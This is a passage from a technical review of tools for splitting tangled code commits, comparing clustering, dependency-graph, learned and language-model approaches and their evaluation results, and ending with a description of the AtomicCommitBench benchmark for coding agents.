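The GitHub study did not measure how well people reviewed the changes, so its results do not contradict Baum and colleagues. A large pull request could merge quickly because the reviewer barely looked at it. The study also excluded pull requests that projects rejected or never merged. If reviewers are more likely to reject large changes, as some earlier studies suggest, developers may have a good reason to keep changes small even if the large ones that are accepted merge almost as fast.

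Kudrjavets and colleagues write that splitting does not reduce the overall time to merge, but they did not test this either. They compared different changes of different sizes and could not tell which pull requests were parts of a larger piece of work. Suppose a developer splits the timeout patch into three pull requests. The fix might merge the same afternoon, while the refactoring waits two days for a reviewer who knows the option parser. Users could then get the fix sooner, but if the release has to wait for all three, the whole patch takes as long as its slowest part. If each pull request also has to wait for the one before it, the total time could be longer than for a single large pull request.

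## Grouping edits by code structure and edit history

In their experiment, Tao and Kim used a tool to sort the edits for the students, and included only the changes it had sorted well. Several other teams built such tools before language models could read code reliably. These tools group edits by signs that they belong together, for example that one uses a function the other defines, or that the programmer made both within a few minutes. They don't work out what an edit is for.

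### The shared procedure

Most of the tools follow the same four steps.

1. Cut the change into units, which can be hunks, single statements or recorded edits.
2. Compare the units, either by giving each pair a similarity score or by drawing a graph that links related ones.
3. Merge similar or linked units into clusters.
4. Return each cluster as a proposed commit.

Many tools group the units by agglomerative clustering. Each unit starts in its own group, and the tool repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until it reaches some stopping point. Stopping too early splits a single bug fix across several commits, while stopping too late leaves unrelated edits in the same commit.

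The result also depends on how the program measures similarity between groups. Suppose it has grouped the timeout fix h1 with the type change h3, and the test h4 has a similarity of 0.8 with h1 but only 0.2 with h3. If the program merges groups whose similarity is above 0.4, complete linkage would leave the test out because it uses the lowest similarity, 0.2, while average linkage would include it because it uses the mean, 0.5.

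Herzig and Zeller's algorithm, which they used to correct bug counts, was the first of this kind. As Dias and colleagues explain, it adds up several measures called confidence voters, including the number of lines between two edits in the same file, the distance between their packages, whether they use the same variables, and how often programmers have changed the two files together. The algorithm requires the number of groups as input, which researchers know when they set up a test but a programmer with an unsorted patch usually does not.

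### Recording edits as they happen

Dias and colleagues wrote their tool, EpiceaUntangler, for Pharo, a version of the Smalltalk language with its own editor. Pharo programs do not declare the types of their variables, so it is hard to tell from the text alone which method a line will call. The researchers therefore also used the programmer's edit history. Each time the programmer saves a change to a class or method, a recorder stores the edit and the time. These records include the intermediate versions that a Git diff leaves out.

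To get examples of correct groups, the researchers asked seven Pharo contributors to sort their own edits by hand at every commit for four months. Five could not spare the time, and their data was too patchy to use. The other two, one of whom was Dias, sorted 24,776 edits into 417 groups.

The researchers compared pairs of edits made less than three days apart, using 13 measures. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that two edits belonged together. Three measures turned out to be nearly enough:

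- the time between the two edits
- the number of other edits in between
- whether both edits were in the same class.

With only these three measures, the model classified about 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 96% with all 13. The researchers were surprised that shared variables, method calls and test runs added little. Most pairs do not belong together, so a model that always kept edits apart would also have fairly high accuracy. The three-measure model's recall and precision are more informative. It found 82% of the pairs that belonged together, and 96% of the pairs it joined were correct.

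The model partly learned each developer's personal habits. Its accuracy was lower, though still above 88%, when the researchers trained it on one developer's edits and tested it on the other's. About 200 edits, or two to five days of work, were enough to train it for one developer.

EpiceaUntangler uses these probabilities for agglomerative clustering. It accepts every merge with a similarity of at least 0.25, and below that it stops at the largest drop in similarity between consecutive merges. If the remaining merges have similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.03, it makes the first two and rejects the third.

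Six other developers then used the tool for two weeks in their normal work, making 2,051 edits in 104 groups. When they wanted to commit, the tool showed its proposed groups, and they dragged any misplaced edits to the right one. The researchers matched the proposed groups with the corrected ones they overlapped most, and calculated the success rate as the share of a commit's edits that were in matching groups. If a developer had to move one edit out of six, the success rate was 5/6, or 83%.

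The median success rate was 91% and the average was 75%, so most commits needed little correction but some came out badly wrong. The researchers found no common cause among the commits with rates below 40%. The rates may be too high, because the developers started from the tool's proposal and may have accepted groups they would not have made themselves. Four of the six developers liked the results, but four complained that the tool showed too many intermediate edits, and one found it "a bit painful to check everything".

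Timing could help with the release part of the timeout patch, because a programmer is likely to update the version number (h5) and the changelog (h6) one after the other. EpiceaUntangler records only edits to classes and methods, so it would first have to cover other files. A larger limitation is that the recorder must be running while the programmer works, so a reviewer who receives a finished patch has no record of the pauses between edits. An agent can make edits for three purposes within a few minutes, so a model trained on human pauses would probably need retraining.

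### Linking definitions to their uses

A finished patch does show which edits depend on each other in the code. Barnett, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, used these dependencies to build ClusterChanges, a tool for reviewers at Microsoft. It puts two hunks in the same group if any of these rules applies:

- Both hunks are in the same method.
- One hunk changes the definition of a type, field or method, and the other changes a place that uses it.
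- Both hunks change places that use the same element, and the definition of that element is in the changed files but is not itself changed.

If the rules link edit A to edit B and B to C, all three go in one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. The tool needs no similarity scores, training data or stopping point.

Barnett and colleagues included the same-method rule because edits to one method are usually related and reviewers rarely read them separately. The tool classifies a group as trivial if it lies entirely within one method or consists of a single hunk outside any method, and as non-trivial otherwise.

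The original tool handles C#, but a reviewer can apply its rules by hand to the timeout patch. Suppose h1 and h2 are in different functions in session.py, and the new test uses the type that h3 changes.

| Hunks | Link in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h3 | the fix uses the changed type | together, correctly |
| h3 and h4 | the test uses the changed type | together, correctly |
| h1 and h2 | none | apart, correctly |
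| h5 and h6 | none | apart, wrongly |

The groups are {h1, h3, h4}, {h2}, {h5} and {h6}. This is much better than making one commit per file. The method fails only on the release, where it separates the changelog edit from the version number edit. A changelog is ordinary text that neither defines nor uses anything in the program, so nothing in the code connects it to the version number.

Small differences in the code could produce a worse result. The same-method rule would join the timeout fix and the parser refactoring if they were in the same function, and the shared-use rule would join them if both changed a call to the same helper function in session.py. Because links form chains, either link would put h1, h2, h3 and h4 in one group. If the test ran the program from outside and never mentioned the changed type, h4 might end up alone.

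Barnett and colleagues ran ClusterChanges on 1,000 randomly chosen changes submitted for review during the development of Microsoft Office 2013. About 45% had exactly one non-trivial group, and nearly 42% had more than one. The second figure is not a reliable estimate of how many changes were composite, since the tool also splits changes that have a single purpose. In changes with many groups, the researchers found that many of the groups belonged together. In some, the programmer had made the same renaming or added the same log message in many methods. In others, the programmer had edited a method and the versions that override it.

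The researchers also asked 20 developers about the tool's groups for their own changes, and 16 judged the non-trivial groups correct and complete. Some wanted to use the tool for future reviews. These judgments are good evidence because an author knows what each edit was for, but the interviews covered only changes with two to five non-trivial groups, as Pârțachi, Dash and colleagues (2020) note in *Flexeme*. Barnett and colleagues checked the other changes themselves. They found that the tool had split every change with more than five groups too finely. Among the changes with one group or none, they found six composite changes, four of which the tool had separated correctly.

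### Testing on artificial composites

Asking authors about their changes is slow, and outsiders often cannot tell how many purposes a commit has. Most researchers therefore make their own composites. They take commits that seem atomic, combine two or more into one patch, and test whether a tool can recover the originals. The original commits serve as the correct answers, so a program can score thousands of results.

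Pârțachi and colleagues took this method from Herzig's work and used it on nine C# projects. They wanted their composites to resemble the work of a programmer who starts a second task before committing the first, so they chose commits that met these conditions:

- One developer made them within 14 days, with no other commit of their own in between.
- They changed parts of the program with similar package names.
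- They involved files that programmers had often changed together.
- Their messages did not repeat words such as "fix" or "feature", which could mean that the commit was already composite.

The researchers then applied the later commits on top of the earlier ones to form a single patch. Sometimes a later commit overwrote everything from an earlier one, so they counted only the purposes that remained. This produced 1,373 composites with two purposes and 239 with three. In a random sample of 30 source commits, 27 were atomic. Two of the other three were composite only because they also tidied comments, which the tool ignores.

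A program scores a result by pairing the tool's groups with the original commits in whichever way makes the most units correct. In the timeout patch, the definition-use method gets five of six hunks right, or 83%. The group {h5} counts as the release commit, and h6 counts as an error.

Leaving the whole patch in one group scores 50%, because that group can be paired with the largest original, {h1, h3, h4}. Making one commit per file also scores 50%. A tool that leaves a two-purpose composite whole always scores at least 50%, since one of the purposes must account for at least half of the units. Splitting too finely can score far lower. If a tool breaks the same composite into 20 pieces, only two can be paired with an original, and every unit in the other 18 counts as wrong.

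High scores on tests that use artificial composite changes may not carry over to real work. *Evaluating Untangling Tools*, an anonymous draft, warns that these changes may differ from the ones programmers make, and the artificial ones are probably easier to separate.

### Comparing names across two versions

Links between definitions and uses can be misleading when many edits involve the same object. Pârțachi and colleagues give an example from a commit to a library for building text-based interfaces. One part of the commit changes how a menu gets its colors, and another changes how the program represents characters. Both parts mostly call methods on an object named Driver, so an approach based on definition-use links might group them together. But the color edits call SetAttribute, while the character edits call AddRune. The researchers' approach, Flexeme, uses such differences in names,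 on the theory that programmers choose different names for different tasks.

Flexeme builds a program dependence graph for the code before the commit and another for the code after it. Each node is a statement or a condition, and a link between two nodes means that one uses data from the other or determines whether the other runs. Flexeme then merges the two graphs. Unchanged statements appear once, and deleted and added statements are labeled with their version. The merged graph shows what the deleted code was connected to, which is missing from the new version's graph.

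The method then adds names to the links. For example, if a statement multiplies tax by salary and stores the result as takehome, the links into "takehome" carry the names "tax" and "salary".

Each changed statement starts as its own group, and Flexeme compares the statements by their neighborhoods, meaning the nodes one step away. It uses a technique called the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. In each round, every node gets a new label made from the labels of its neighbors, so the labels gradually describe more of the surrounding graph. If G₀ is the original pair of neighborhoods and G₁ to Gₙ are the relabeled versions, the similarity is

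K(G₀) + K(G₁) + … + K(Gₙ),

where K measures how far the two neighborhoods have the same labels. Flexeme then merges groups by complete linkage and stops when no two groups have a similarity of at least 0.5. Nobody has to tell it the number of purposes.

Pârțachi and colleagues tested Flexeme and their own versions of ClusterChanges and Herzig's algorithm on their artificial composites. They also tested a hybrid that applies Herzig's voters to the new two-version graph.

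| Method | Median accuracy | Median time | Told the number of purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | 0.13 | 1.4 s | no |
| Herzig's algorithm | 0.67 | 117 s | yes |
| Herzig's voters on the new graph | 0.83 | 10.3 s | yes |
| Flexeme | 0.81 | 9.6 s | no |

Flexeme was more accurate than Herzig's original algorithm, even with less information. A hybrid that used Herzig's voters with the new graph did about as well as Flexeme, so the graph probably accounts for much of the improvement, rather than the comparison of names. But the hybrid was also given the number of groups, so this comparison is not quite fair to Flexeme.

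ClusterChanges' score of 0.13 seems to contradict the good opinion Microsoft's developers had of it. Pârțachi and colleagues suggest two reasons. They scored the trivial groups, which the original tool treats separately, and links between definitions and uses miss some relations between edits. Both would leave many small groups, which the scoring method penalizes heavily. They also stress that ClusterChanges did much better on the changes it was built for.

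A bigger problem for everyday use is that Flexeme often splits commits that need no splitting. It left 63% of atomic commits whole and wrongly split the other 37%. If 20 of every 100 commits are composite, Flexeme would needlessly split about 30 of the remaining 80, so there would be more false alarms than real composites. These mistakes are usually small, since 93% of the statements in atomic commits still had the right label, but someone would have to notice and undo them.

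Building the graph takes another 45 seconds on average, which is too slow for a programmer waiting to commit. Pârțachi and colleagues propose running the tool on a build server and giving reviewers a report with the suggested groups.

### Combining several kinds of links

*SmartCommit*, a tool for Java, combines several of the clues that the earlier methods used separately. It builds a graph whose nodes are hunks and whose links vary in strength. *UTANGO* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2022) lists hard, soft, refactoring and cosmetic links among SmartCommit's link types. A refactoring link could, for example, join the scattered edits of a single renaming, which ClusterChanges tended to separate. SmartCommit then removes the weaker links, and each set of hunks that are still connected forms a group.

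It can also group edits to non-Java files by file type. This might put the version number and the changelog together, but only if both were in the same type of file.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested SmartCommit on 3,000 artificial composite commits from ten open-source projects. Its median accuracy was between 71% and 84% without help from a developer. They also had 83 engineers at an international IT company use it for nine months, and concluded that it helped the engineers submit single-purpose commits with acceptable time and effort.

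### Learning which edits belong together

All of these links can miss edits that share a purpose. Li and colleagues describe a commit in JHotDraw, a Java drawing program. To prevent a crash, the programmer replaced an empty value with an empty list in three nearly identical definitions. None of the three depends on the others, so a method that groups edits only by links in the code would separate them.

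Similar edits can also have different purposes. In another JHotDraw commit, the programmer added the same check in two places to fix two bugs, one in dragging figures and one in hovering over them. The two new lines are identical, so only the surrounding code shows that they fix different bugs.

Earlier researchers had used a project's history to find composite commits. Kirinuki and colleagues flagged a commit if it contained all the edits of an earlier commit plus some others. According to Pârțachi and colleagues, more than half of the flagged commits were composite. But this method cannot detect a composite commit whose parts are all new.

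Li and colleagues instead trained a model, UTango, on past commits to learn which edits go together. It starts with Flexeme's two-version graph.

1. It turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, by averaging the numbers for its words and adding a label for old, new or unchanged.
2. A graph convolutional network, a neural network that works on graphs, adjusts each embedding according to the statements linked to it.
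3. For each changed statement, the model also summarizes the unchanged statements within two steps and combines the summary with the statement's own embedding. Identical edits in different places therefore get different embeddings.
4. It merges groups by average linkage until no two are similar enough. The model learns this threshold in training, when it compares its groups with the original commits.
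5. A separate program looks for near-copies among the changed code. If most of a statement's copies are in another group, UTango moves the statement there.

The researchers used Flexeme's 1,612 C# composites and about 14,000 new Java ones. They trained the model on the oldest 80% of each set, adjusted its settings on the next 10%, and tested it on the newest 10%.

Li and colleagues also changed the scoring. Flexeme's accuracy of 0.81 covers every statement in the graph, including unchanged ones, which they say all the methods get right by default. The table instead shows the share of changed statements that each method grouped correctly.

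| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| UTango | 45% | 34% |
| Herzig's voters on Flexeme's graph | 35% | not tested |
| Flexeme | 33% | not tested |
| SmartCommit | not tested | 30% |
| Herzig's algorithm | 29% | not tested |
| One group per file | not tested | 25% |
| Definition-use and same-method links | not tested | 23% |
| ClusterChanges | 8% | not tested |
| Everything in one group | not tested | 17% |

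UTango did best on both sets. The surrounding code seems to matter, since removing it lowered the C# score from 45% to 40%, while removing the search for copies lowered it only to 43%. Training on 60% of the composites instead of 80% had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 37%.

The C# scores are hard to interpret, however. Under the paper's scoring rule, leaving a two-purpose composite unsplit would score at least 50%. UTango scored 44% on these composites and Flexeme 32%. Either the researchers calculated the scores more strictly than they describe, or every tool did worse than leaving the composites unsplit.

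The Java composites had between 2 and 32 purposes. Leaving them whole scored only 17%, so many of them must have had six or more. Real composites are usually simpler. In most of the projects Herzig and Zeller studied, no commit had more than four purposes. The Java test may therefore exaggerate how badly the tools would do on ordinary work.

SmartCommit's 30% is also far below the 71% to 84% that Shen and colleagues reported, even though Li and colleagues made their composites by the same procedure. The two teams probably measured accuracy differently, so scores from the two papers should not be compared.

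How often a tool gets everything right is the most useful figure for someone who wants to commit the groups without checking them. In the Java test, UTango sorted every changed statement correctly in 116 of roughly 1,400 composites, and SmartCommit did so in 109. In the C# test, UTango did so in 19 of about 160, and Flexeme in 13. By this measure, UTango has almost no lead over SmartCommit, and even the best tool makes at least one mistake in about nine in ten composites.

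### Letting the programmer correct the groups

Mistakes are common in automatic grouping, so programmers need a quick way to find and fix them. In *ChangeBeadsThreader*, Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki (2020) argue that no automatic method can be perfect because it is often unclear what counts as one task. Their tool creates an initial grouping and then helps the programmer change it.

It works on a Java project's recorded edits, and its first attempt is a simpler version of EpiceaUntangler's method. For each pair of edits it measures the time between them, the number of edits in between, and whether they are in the same class and the same method. The distance between edits a and b is a weighted sum of these four measures,

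d(a, b) = α₁M₁(a, b) + α₂M₂(a, b) + α₃M₃(a, b) + α₄M₄(a, b),

and the tool puts the two edits together if the distance is below a threshold.

Yamashita and colleagues give an example of incorrect grouping, using eight edits to a small program. Edits 1 and 2 add log messages, 3 and 4 correct the arguments of a call, 5 and 7 rename one method, and 6 and 8 rename another. The tool proposes {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, because it gives too much weight to whether the programmer made edits in quick succession.

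To fix {2, 3, 4}, the programmer first has to notice that one edit does not belong. An ordinary diff shows the changed lines but not which recorded edit each came from, so the programmer might have to open the edits one at a time. ChangeBeadsThreader shows all the edits in one diff and colors each line by its group. The programmer can see that the log message is out of place, click on it and move it to a new group.

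The programmer now needs to group edit 2 with the other log message, which could be in any of the remaining groups. To help find it, the tool draws a map that shows each edit as a colored dot, placed horizontally by when the programmer made the edit and vertically by where it is in the code. Edit 1 is close to edit 2 in both directions, so it is an obvious candidate, and the programmer can check the combined diff before merging the two. The renamings take more work, because the programmer has to split both groups and recombine the pieces.

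When the programmer is satisfied, the tool reorders the recorded edits and squashes each group into one commit. Finding an order in which the code runs after every commit is a separate problem. Yamashita and colleagues describe no trial with users, so it is unclear how much time the map and the colored diff save. They do address the main complaint about EpiceaUntangler, that people had to check too many small edits.

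The effort of correcting a grouping also depends on the kind of mistake. After the definition-use method sorts the timeout patch, the programmer only has to merge the version number with the changelog. If a shared helper function had joined the parser refactoring to the fix, the programmer would have to notice the mistake inside a group of four hunks that otherwise belong together. Slightly too many splits may therefore be easier to correct than too few, even when two tools are equally accurate.

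## Grouping edits by purpose with language models

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, can often infer the purpose of an edit. In the timeout patch, the definition-use method did not group the version number edit with the changelog edit, but a language model given both can identify them as work on the same release.

*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the search engine Elasticsearch. A programmer extended a test to cover a new index, making one edit to create the index, one to query it and one to delete it. The edits are in three separate loops, and each hard-codes the index's name, so a dependency graph has no link between them. The researchers also sampled 734 commits from two C# projects, Lean and Nancy. In 71% of the Lean commits and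 62% of the Nancy commits, some edits belonged together although neither data nor control flow connected them.

The opposite problem arises in the shadow-maint commit described earlier, which changes a variable's type and corrects a function's name. Both edits involve the same variable, so a method that follows variables would group them. Zhu, Mao and colleagues use this commit to argue that a tool should infer the purpose of each edit before grouping it.

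### How ColaUntangle settles disagreements

Hou and colleagues' system, ColaUntangle, distinguishes explicit and implicit dependencies between edits. Two edits have an explicit dependency if one uses data from the other or determines whether the other runs. They have an implicit dependency if they are similar in meaning, wording or structure, or if both are cosmetic, which the researchers define to include formatting and refactoring.

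Three agents use these rules. Each is a language model with its own instructions and, unlike a coding agent, does not edit the repository.

1. The system builds dependence graphs of the old and new code and merges them, as Flexeme does.
2. It extracts two smaller graphs. The explicit one has only the changed statements, with a link wherever a chain of dependencies connects two of them, even through unchanged code. The implicit one has the changed statements and their immediate neighbors.
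3. One worker agent receives the diff and the explicit graph, and another receives the diff and the implicit graph. Each proposes a grouping and explains it.
4. A reviewer agent combines the two proposals.
5. Each worker accepts the combined version or offers a correction. If either objects, the reviewer revises the grouping and asks again. After three rounds, the reviewer decides.

The workers' first proposals differed in 49% of commits, but long exchanges were uncommon because both workers accepted the reviewer's first combined version in about three quarters of all commits.

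### What the gains of 44% and 82% mean

Hou and colleagues tested ColaUntangle on the artificial composites from the previous section, 1,612 in C# and about 14,000 in Java. They ran it with DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024. The best earlier method was HD-GNN, a neural network from 2024 that looks for hidden links between edits. The table gives the share of changed statements that each method grouped correctly.

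| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% |
| One plain prompt to DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 59% |
| The same, with a request to think step by step | 61% | 63% |
| ColaUntangle | 72% | 69% |

ColaUntangle's reported gains of 44% in C# and 82% in Java are relative to HD-GNN. In absolute terms, they are 22 and 31 percentage points. Much of this came from the language model alone, since a single plain prompt gained 10 of the 22 points in C# and 21 of the 31 in Java.

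HD-GNN's C# score is also easy to beat, because leaving every composite whole should score at least 47%. The researchers probably copied the older methods' scores from earlier papers, since their table has gaps where those papers gave no figure. Those papers may have used a different selection of composites, so the comparison may not be exact.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed parts of ColaUntangle and measured accuracy on both languages combined.

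| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 71% |
| Without the explicit graph | 69% |
| Without the implicit graph | 66% |
| Without either graph | 65% |
| One agent for both kinds of dependency, no consultation | 59% |
| Explicit worker alone | 57% |
| Implicit worker alone | 56% |

Consultation made the largest difference, 12 points, but it requires 5 to 12 model requests per commit instead of one. The study did not test whether sending the plain prompt several times and combining the answers would work as well, so it is unclear how much the division into roles matters. The choice of model mattered little. The system scored between 67% and 69% with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235b and Claude Sonnet 4.

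The researchers then examined 50 composites where ColaUntangle's grouping differed from the answer key. In 34 of them, it had split the edits more finely. Half of these were arguably not mistakes, because the supposedly atomic source commit contained unrelated edits. One such commit reworded some comments and changed a method's signature more than 240 lines away. The scores therefore understate how many of the groupings are reasonable. In the other 16 composites, ColaUntangle had joined edits from different commits, usually because the edits were nearly identical.

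A grouping can score perfectly by matching the original commits and still not satisfy a reviewer. Four experienced developers rated ColaUntangle's explanations for a sample of commits at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but one of the lowest marks went to a grouping that matched exactly. It separated a bug fix, its tests and a new version number, and the developer who rated it thought the fix and its tests belonged together, as Google's guide recommends.

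### Inferring the purpose of each edit

Zhu and colleagues built Atomizer, which asks a language model about each edit separately before it forms any groups.

1. It joins changed statements that depend on each other into small units, and adds only the unchanged code needed to understand them, such as a variable's declaration.
2. For each unit, a prompt tells the model to describe what changed in the code, then how this affects the program's behavior, then why the developer needed it. The model chooses one of seven categories (bug fix, feature, refactoring, performance, documentation, test or other) and writes a one-line summary of the purpose.
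3. A grouping agent takes the units one at a time. It considers only existing groups in the same category, and either adds the unit to the one whose summary fits or starts a new group. After each addition, it updates the group's summary.
4. A reviewing agent finds the largest part of each group that a single purpose can explain, and rejects any units left over. The grouping agent moves those units to other groups or to new ones, and the reviewing agent checks the result. This can happen up to three times.

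The category rule could separate related edits in the timeout patch. The test h4 could join the fix only if the first step had already put them in one unit. The changelog would count as documentation and the version number probably as "other", so the release edits would also stay separate.

The later steps do not split units either. In the shadow-maint commit, one edit changes the declaration of a variable that the other edit uses. The first step, as the paper describes it, would seem to join these edits before the model infers their purposes. The paper presents this commit as one that Atomizer handles correctly, but does not explain how the two edits stay separate.

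On the C# composites, Atomizer grouped 57.0% of changed statements correctly, compared with 50.5% for HD-GNN. Its lead in Java was about 5.5 points. Every part of the method appears to matter:

- With raw diffs in place of the small units, accuracy fell to 48.1%.
- With a simple request for a summary in place of the what-how-why prompt, it fell to 49.8%.
- Without the reviewing agent, it fell to 51.2%.

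The reviewing agent mostly splits groups further. In 80% of the cases where it rejected an edit, that edit ended up in a new group of its own. About 85% of C# commits passed the first review, but two thirds of the composite changes with more than 16 purposes needed all three rounds of review.

Puzzlingly, Atomizer scored lower with DeepSeek-V3 on the C# data (56.4%) than a plain prompt to the same model did in Hou and colleagues' test (60%). The difference may come from the choice of composites, since Zhu and colleagues say they tested only on the newest 10%. But they did not try a plain prompt themselves, so their results do not show that Atomizer's several agents do better than a single request to the same model.

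### Large commits and real commits

Zhu and colleagues also divided the C# composites by the size of their dependency graphs.

| Nodes in the graph | Composites | HD-GNN | Atomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 605 | 53.7% | 59.6% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 385 | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| 2,000 to 7,000 | 513 | 46.5% | 58.5% |
| Over 7,000 | 109 | 41.4% | 57.6% |

HD-GNN got much worse as the graphs grew, while Atomizer lost only two points. The graphs include unchanged code, so a small edit in a large file can produce a large graph. The table therefore mainly shows that Atomizer works well despite irrelevant surrounding code, which its first step removes. Language models may still do worse when there are many edits. Hou and colleagues found that ColaUntangle tended to be less accurate in projects whose composite commits had more changed statements.

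The table's four rows add up to all 1,612 composites, although the paper describes training HD-GNN on 80% of them. If HD-GNN's results include its training data, the table understates Atomizer's lead.

Better evidence comes from a small set of real commits that expert developers had sorted by hand. Atomizer grouped 61.6% of the changed statements correctly in C# and 64.7% in Java, compared with 43.4% and 48.9% for HD-GNN. This lead of 16 to 18 points is much larger than Atomizer's lead on the artificial composites, which suggests that its advantage does not depend on how researchers build them. However, the set of real commits covers only a few projects.

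### Whether the models had seen the answers

The source commits and messages for all these tests are public, so they may have been in a language model's training data. The model could then be partly reproducing memorized groupings of edits, even if the commits had never been combined in the same way before.

To check this, Hou and colleagues made 300 new composites from commits written after DeepSeek-V3's release. Compared with its results on the original data, ColaUntangle's score fell from 72% to 70% in C# and from 69% to 66% in Java. The plain prompt's score fell slightly more, from 60% to 57% and from 59% to 55%. These drops could reflect some memorization, harder commits or chance, but they are far too small to account for the lead over HD-GNN. Zhu and colleagues describe no such test for Atomizer.

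### Whether a commit needs splitting

The artificial test sets contain only composite commits, so these results do not show how often ColaUntangle or Atomizer would split an already atomic commit. Flexeme often made this mistake, and most of the ColaUntangle errors that the researchers examined were splits absent from the answer key. A separate program could first check whether a commit has more than one purpose.

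Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) tested language models on this task in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*. They used seven labels from Conventional Commits, a widely used format for commit messages: feature, fix, refactoring, documentation, test, build and continuous integration (automated checks). They combined single-label commits into 1,750 artificial ones, 350 for each number of labels from one to five. The model had to name every label that applied.

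They measured errors by Hamming loss, the share of the seven labels that the model gets wrong. If a commit contains a fix, a refactoring and a test, and the model misses only the test, the loss is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The first version of the study, from January 2026, used Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, reduced its average loss from about 0.25 to between 0.14 and 0.15. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, had a loss of about 0.10. The small model did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on commits with one label, but worse on all the others. In a revised version, the researchers fine-tuned the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which did better than GPT-4.1 however many labels a commit had. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so this does not show that small models can match the best current ones.

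Errors generally increased with the number of labels, but in the revised study they peaked at three or four labels and fell at five. The error measure may explain the drop, because a model that always named all seven labels would get four wrong on a commit with three labels but only two wrong on a commit with five.

In the first version, losses hardly changed when the researchers shortened the diffs by cutting the limit for each commit from 12,288 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to 1,024, while keeping the file names and the first edits. One reason may be that file paths often show whether an edit changes tests, documentation or build settings. Telling a fix from a refactoring is harder because it depends on the purpose of the edit.

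Like Watanabe and colleagues' labels for pull requests, these labels are an imperfect guide to whether a commit needs splitting. The model also labels the commit as a whole rather than its individual lines, so another tool would still have to sort the lines into groups.

### How much commit messages help

Giving the models the commit message as well as the diff reduced the loss by up to 44% in Koh and colleagues' first version and up to 31% in the revised one. Including the message added only about 0.04 seconds. But each artificial commit's message combined the messages of its parts, so it usually described every purpose. The model gets much less help when a programmer writes only "fix timeout" on a mixed commit.

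*LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (Opu, Wang and Chowdhury, 2025) found a similar benefit with real commits. The study gave models 1,764 changes to single Java methods and asked whether each was part of a bug fix. Adding the commit message to the diff raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.732 to 0.877. F1 combines the share of bug fixes the model found with the share of changes it labeled as fixes that really were.

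This probably overstates the benefit for tangled commits. Only 307 of the changes came from bug-fixing commits that touched several methods, where the researchers judged each method by hand. For the other 1,457, the correct answer depended on whether any bug-fixing commit had changed the method. Researchers usually identify such commits from their messages, so the message could reveal the answer.

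Commit messages can also mislead a model. In PMD, a tool that checks source code, one commit's message described a bug fix, but the only change to one of the methods was a variable renamed from "occurance" to "occ". GPT-4o wrongly classified this change as part of the fix when asked for a one-word answer, but got it right when told to explain its reasoning first. Across the whole dataset, however, asking for reasoning alone reduced the F1 score to 0.846, while adding two worked examples raised it to 0.883.

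Neither ColaUntangle nor Atomizer uses commit messages. Zhu and colleagues left them out because they are often incomplete or missing. Hou and colleagues plan to use them when they exist, but a coding agent's finished patch may not have a message.

### Time and cost

ColaUntangle takes about 72 seconds per commit and spends half of that time on the consultation. Hou and colleagues give $2.92 as the cost of 100 commits and also as the cost of one. The figure for 100 commits, about 3 cents each, must be right, because Atomizer costs about the same with the same model. With GPT-4o, Atomizer averages 48 seconds, 16,500 tokens and 5.3 cents for a C# composite, and 63 seconds, 20,100 tokens and 6.4 cents for a Java one. Inferring the purposes uses 72% of the tokens.

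These times are close to Flexeme's, so ColaUntangle and Atomizer are also better suited to running in the background before a review. Zhu and colleagues suggest using older methods for simple commits and language models only for difficult ones, although this would require a reliable way to tell the two kinds of commit apart.

Splitting agents' patches can take much more time and computation. Jiang and colleagues adapted Atomizer to Python and ran it on their 131 agent patches, where it took about 25 minutes per patch and produced 46,000 tokens of output. About a quarter of the resulting histories included a version whose tests would not load. The adaptation and the choice of model may account for some of the extra time, but Atomizer also has to analyze every unit separately, and these patches were large.

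## How well coding agents split a finished patch

ColaUntangle and Atomizer take a language model through a fixed series of steps. A developer can instead give a coding agent the finished patch, let it explore the repository, and ask it to divide the patch into commits. AtomicCommitBench, which Lin and colleagues released in July 2026, tests how well agents do this. The best agent they tried matched the developers' grouping clearly better than a rule of one commit per file did, but was still far from a full match.

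### 800 finished changes

AtomicCommitBench has 800 cases, called episodes, from ten mature Python projects. Each episode is a run of two to eight consecutive commits that one developer made within 48 hours. Lin and colleagues squashed each run into a single patch and recorded which commit each hunk came from. The result resembles the patch the developer would have submitted if they had committed all the work at once.

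The agent receives the hunks and can inspect the code or run its own analysis. The researchers ask it for a sequence of atomic commits that a person could review, and tell it that hunks from one file may belong to different commits. They give no examples and do not say how many commits to make. The agent returns an ordered list of commits, each with its hunk numbers and a short message that does not count toward the score.

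The researchers then check three things:

- Replay: do the commits apply in order and end in the intended code?
- Grouping: how closely do the commits match the developer's?
- Containment: if someone removes one of the commits from the final code, do the resulting test failures point to that commit alone?

For the third check, the researchers revert each proposed commit separately and rerun the tests that the patch modified. If an agent splits one fix across two commits, reverting either of them can break the same test. If it puts two unrelated changes in one commit, reverting that commit breaks the tests for both changes.

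### How the grouping score works

Lin and colleagues measure grouping with the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which compares two groupings by looking at pairs of hunks. Let N be the number of possible pairs, A the number that the agent put together, B the number that the developer put together, and S the number that both put together. If the agent's groups kept their sizes but someone shuffled the hunks among them, the average value of S would be E = A × B / N. The score is

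ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E).

Identical groupings score 1, because S, A and B are then equal. Groupings score about 0 when they share no more pairs than expected by chance.

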